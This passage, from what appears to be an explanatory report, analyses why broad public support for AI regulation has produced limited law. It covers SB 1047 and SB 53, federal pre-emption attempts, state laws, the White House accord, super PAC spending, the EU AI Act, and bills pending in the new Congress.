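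Both camps included people from the industry. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom said the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, whether or not they were used for risky purposes. His objection was about how to regulate AI, so a voter who wanted regulation could have agreed with it.

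### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. State attorneys general and governors from both parties campaigned against it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had supported the moratorium also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

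The idea came up repeatedly. The table is based mainly on two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*.

| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | The Senate removed it |
| November 2025 | Republicans in Congress propose similar language | It failed |
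| December 2025 | Trump's executive order sets up a task force to sue states and withholds some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws | In force, but an order can't repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law by early December |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes to declare that federal rules override conflicting state laws | It asked for public comments |
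| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a bill from both parties, would bar new state rules in three areas | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

Republican lawmakers tried again in November to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) counts this as the second failed attempt in Congress. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

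The public mostly opposed overriding state AI laws unless pollsters offered a national law instead. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters by Demand Progress. In it, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who voted to block state AI laws. The poll's sponsor opposes blocking these laws, and voters who say this to a pollster may not remember the vote at the next election. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries declined to take a position that week.

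In this case Congress did what most voters wanted, but only by not passing a federal override. Opponents had to stop a bill, which is much easier than passing one. The executive order, which needed no vote in Congress, went ahead.

### What the states passed

A year after the veto, having asked a group of experts for advice, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same legislator, Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who report dangers. It doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

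New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. As a result, both laws rely mainly on disclosure. In August 2025, Illinois addressed a narrower problem by banning AI systems from providing therapy.

Voters in these states probably wanted at least this much. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports a January 2026 poll in ten competitive House districts, including one in California and one in New York. In that poll, 81% preferred guardrails and 8% preferred no regulation. The institute's wording tends to raise support for guardrails, but hardly by enough to reverse a 73-point lead.

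Results in other states were mixed. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked him to veto it. Colorado weakened its 2024 AI law after the federal government and Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety plans and incident reports in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

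Most state AI laws have little to do with advanced AI. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) report in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* that 38 states enacted roughly 100 AI laws in 2025, mostly on practical matters such as consumer protection, children's safety and how state agencies use AI. CCIA counts 131 laws. State legislatures are active on AI, but the number of laws doesn't show whether they share safety researchers' main worry.

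### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

The accord was voluntary, but most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll had preferred a required government review before release to a voluntary one. It came 17 days after Dario Amodei had called for slower development and outside evaluators, so it responded to the companies' own warnings at least as much as to the polls. It also let a president who opposed slowing AI down show that he was doing something. A voluntary accord can start sooner than a law because it doesn't need a majority in Congress,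 but companies can drop out of it.

### Why broad support doesn't easily become law

The main reason is probably that politicians risk little by ignoring a popular demand that hardly anyone votes on. Only about 1% of voters named AI as their top issue in 2026. This also fits the difference in how politicians treat AI safety and data centres, since voters could punish them for approving data centres.

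Political spending by organised groups is another possible reason, although in 2026 they spent on both sides. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI. Super PACs are funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two networks' results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
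|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Public First's total is its own count, and neither total has been audited. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's analysis of Federal Election Commission records, published shortly before the election in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had also passed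 more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules.

The most expensive fight was over Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. He lost even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, so the defeat is hard to attribute to its money. Other politicians may still have taken the loss as a warning. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in the House with Public First's help.

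Both networks were small compared with the biggest spenders. The Straits Times' *Spending binge by Musk, crypto and AI hit voter wall* puts Musk's spending at more than $445 million and the cryptocurrency industry's at $166 million, and notes that both lost key races. Money may matter more between elections, when few voters are watching. CCIA, for example, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue its economist expects from faster AI adoption, and no independent estimate supports the figure.

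The way lawmakers reach agreement also tends to weaken the rules. Jacobson and colleagues followed four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022 and found that both parties supported transparency but divided over racial bias and strict enforcement. Idaho unanimously passed a law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial, but only after the bill's sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. In 2019, Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, requiring employers to tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. In the survey, 67% of Democratic legislators but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to softer methods.

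California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 followed a similar pattern, although Democrats controlled the state throughout. A poll can find 80% support for "guardrails" because each respondent imagines the guardrails they like. Legislators have to choose specific ones, and each choice loses some supporters.

Neither party has much to gain by taking the lead on AI. Parties usually prefer to campaign on issues where voters already trust them, and few Americans think either party has an advantage on this issue. Chueri and Törnberg also found that no type of party clearly owned it in the 33 parliaments, though that could tempt an ambitious party to claim it.

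The dispute over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI divides people who otherwise agree. Fiefia and Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, both told a conference in December that AI needs more oversight. But Schruers wants one standard for companies that operate nationwide, while Fiefia wants states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety, and called a three-year ban on state rules "a lifetime in AI". A member of Congress can therefore support regulation in general and still vote against every bill that gives control to what they consider the wrong level of government.

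Politicians seem to worry more than voters about losing to China. *What Washington Says About AGI* found that most members who had spoken about AI were thinking about relations with China, and that the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to care only about that. In the polls, most voters preferred caution even when the question mentioned China. Politicians may be better informed about the military consequences, or they may hear more often from companies that use China as an argument against regulation.

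Some lawmakers may also have found the arguments weak. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* criticises a leading argument for existential risk and says that so much political concern needs a strong case to justify it. A legislator who agreed could reasonably support rules on fraud and hacking but vote against a bill like SB 1047.

### What the EU and Britain show

The European Union passed the most comprehensive AI law without much public pressure. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024. During the final negotiations, about 90% of Germans wanted legal requirements for AI, but only 23% had heard of the EU's plan to regulate it.

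The EU can more easily pass an AI law without strong public demand because the Commission proposes laws as part of its normal work, and its officials don't need the issue to win an election. Public attention may still have influenced the AI Act's content, since negotiators added most of the rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, after ChatGPT became famous. Strong public demand therefore isn't necessary for an AI law, at least where officials already want one and voters don't object, though one case can't show how often that happens.

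Public support doesn't seem to be enough in Britain either. *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported a poll in which the public wanted far stricter rules than the government did. More than 100 lawmakers have since backed a campaign for rules on the most powerful systems, run by the non-profit ControlAI, according to The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. That is out of roughly 1,700, because the campaign counts members of the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as the House of Commons. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, says most lawmakers still haven't heard of superintelligence. His claim is plausible, but it also gives people a reason to fund his campaign.

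ControlAI also drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time. The government largely decides what Parliament debates, even when British voters and a few dozen MPs want a law.

### What the public expects from the government

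In a May 2026 CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,064 American adults, two-thirds said US policy certainly or probably would not make sure that people use AI in appropriate ways. Majorities of every age group and education level agreed, as did most Democrats and independents, while Republicans were divided. Those who doubted US policy were especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs.

Respondents weren't asked why, so the two-thirds include people who think politicians don't care, others who think politicians aren't competent, and perhaps some who think no policy could work. Party loyalty probably also explains part of the result, since Republicans controlled the White House and Congress at the time. By October, most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that neither Trump nor Congress took AI's risks seriously.

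### Since the November elections

The new Congress will meet in January 2027 with many more members who have promised to regulate AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They still can't pass laws alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

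Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, lists more than a dozen proposals. Several of them deal directly with advanced AI, including these three:

- The **FRONTIER Act** would require outside audits and incident reports, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.
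- The **AI Kill Switch Act** would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the government order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- The **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal safety agency exists.

The FRONTIER Act probably has the best chance of passing, because it already had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline under which the bill would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues add that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes. That would please the states and many Democrats, but the bill could lose the Republican votes it needs.

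More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and inform Congress quickly when AI systems malfunction. But some future committee leaders have been lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

States may move faster. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. Many of the winners campaigned on data centres.

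The bill that made the most progress in November was also about electricity. It would speed up federal permits and protect households from paying for data centres' power, and the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it six days after the election. Senators had introduced it in September, and its other provisions may have attracted many of the votes. But unlike the bills on advanced AI, it deals with a cost that voters can see on their electricity bills.
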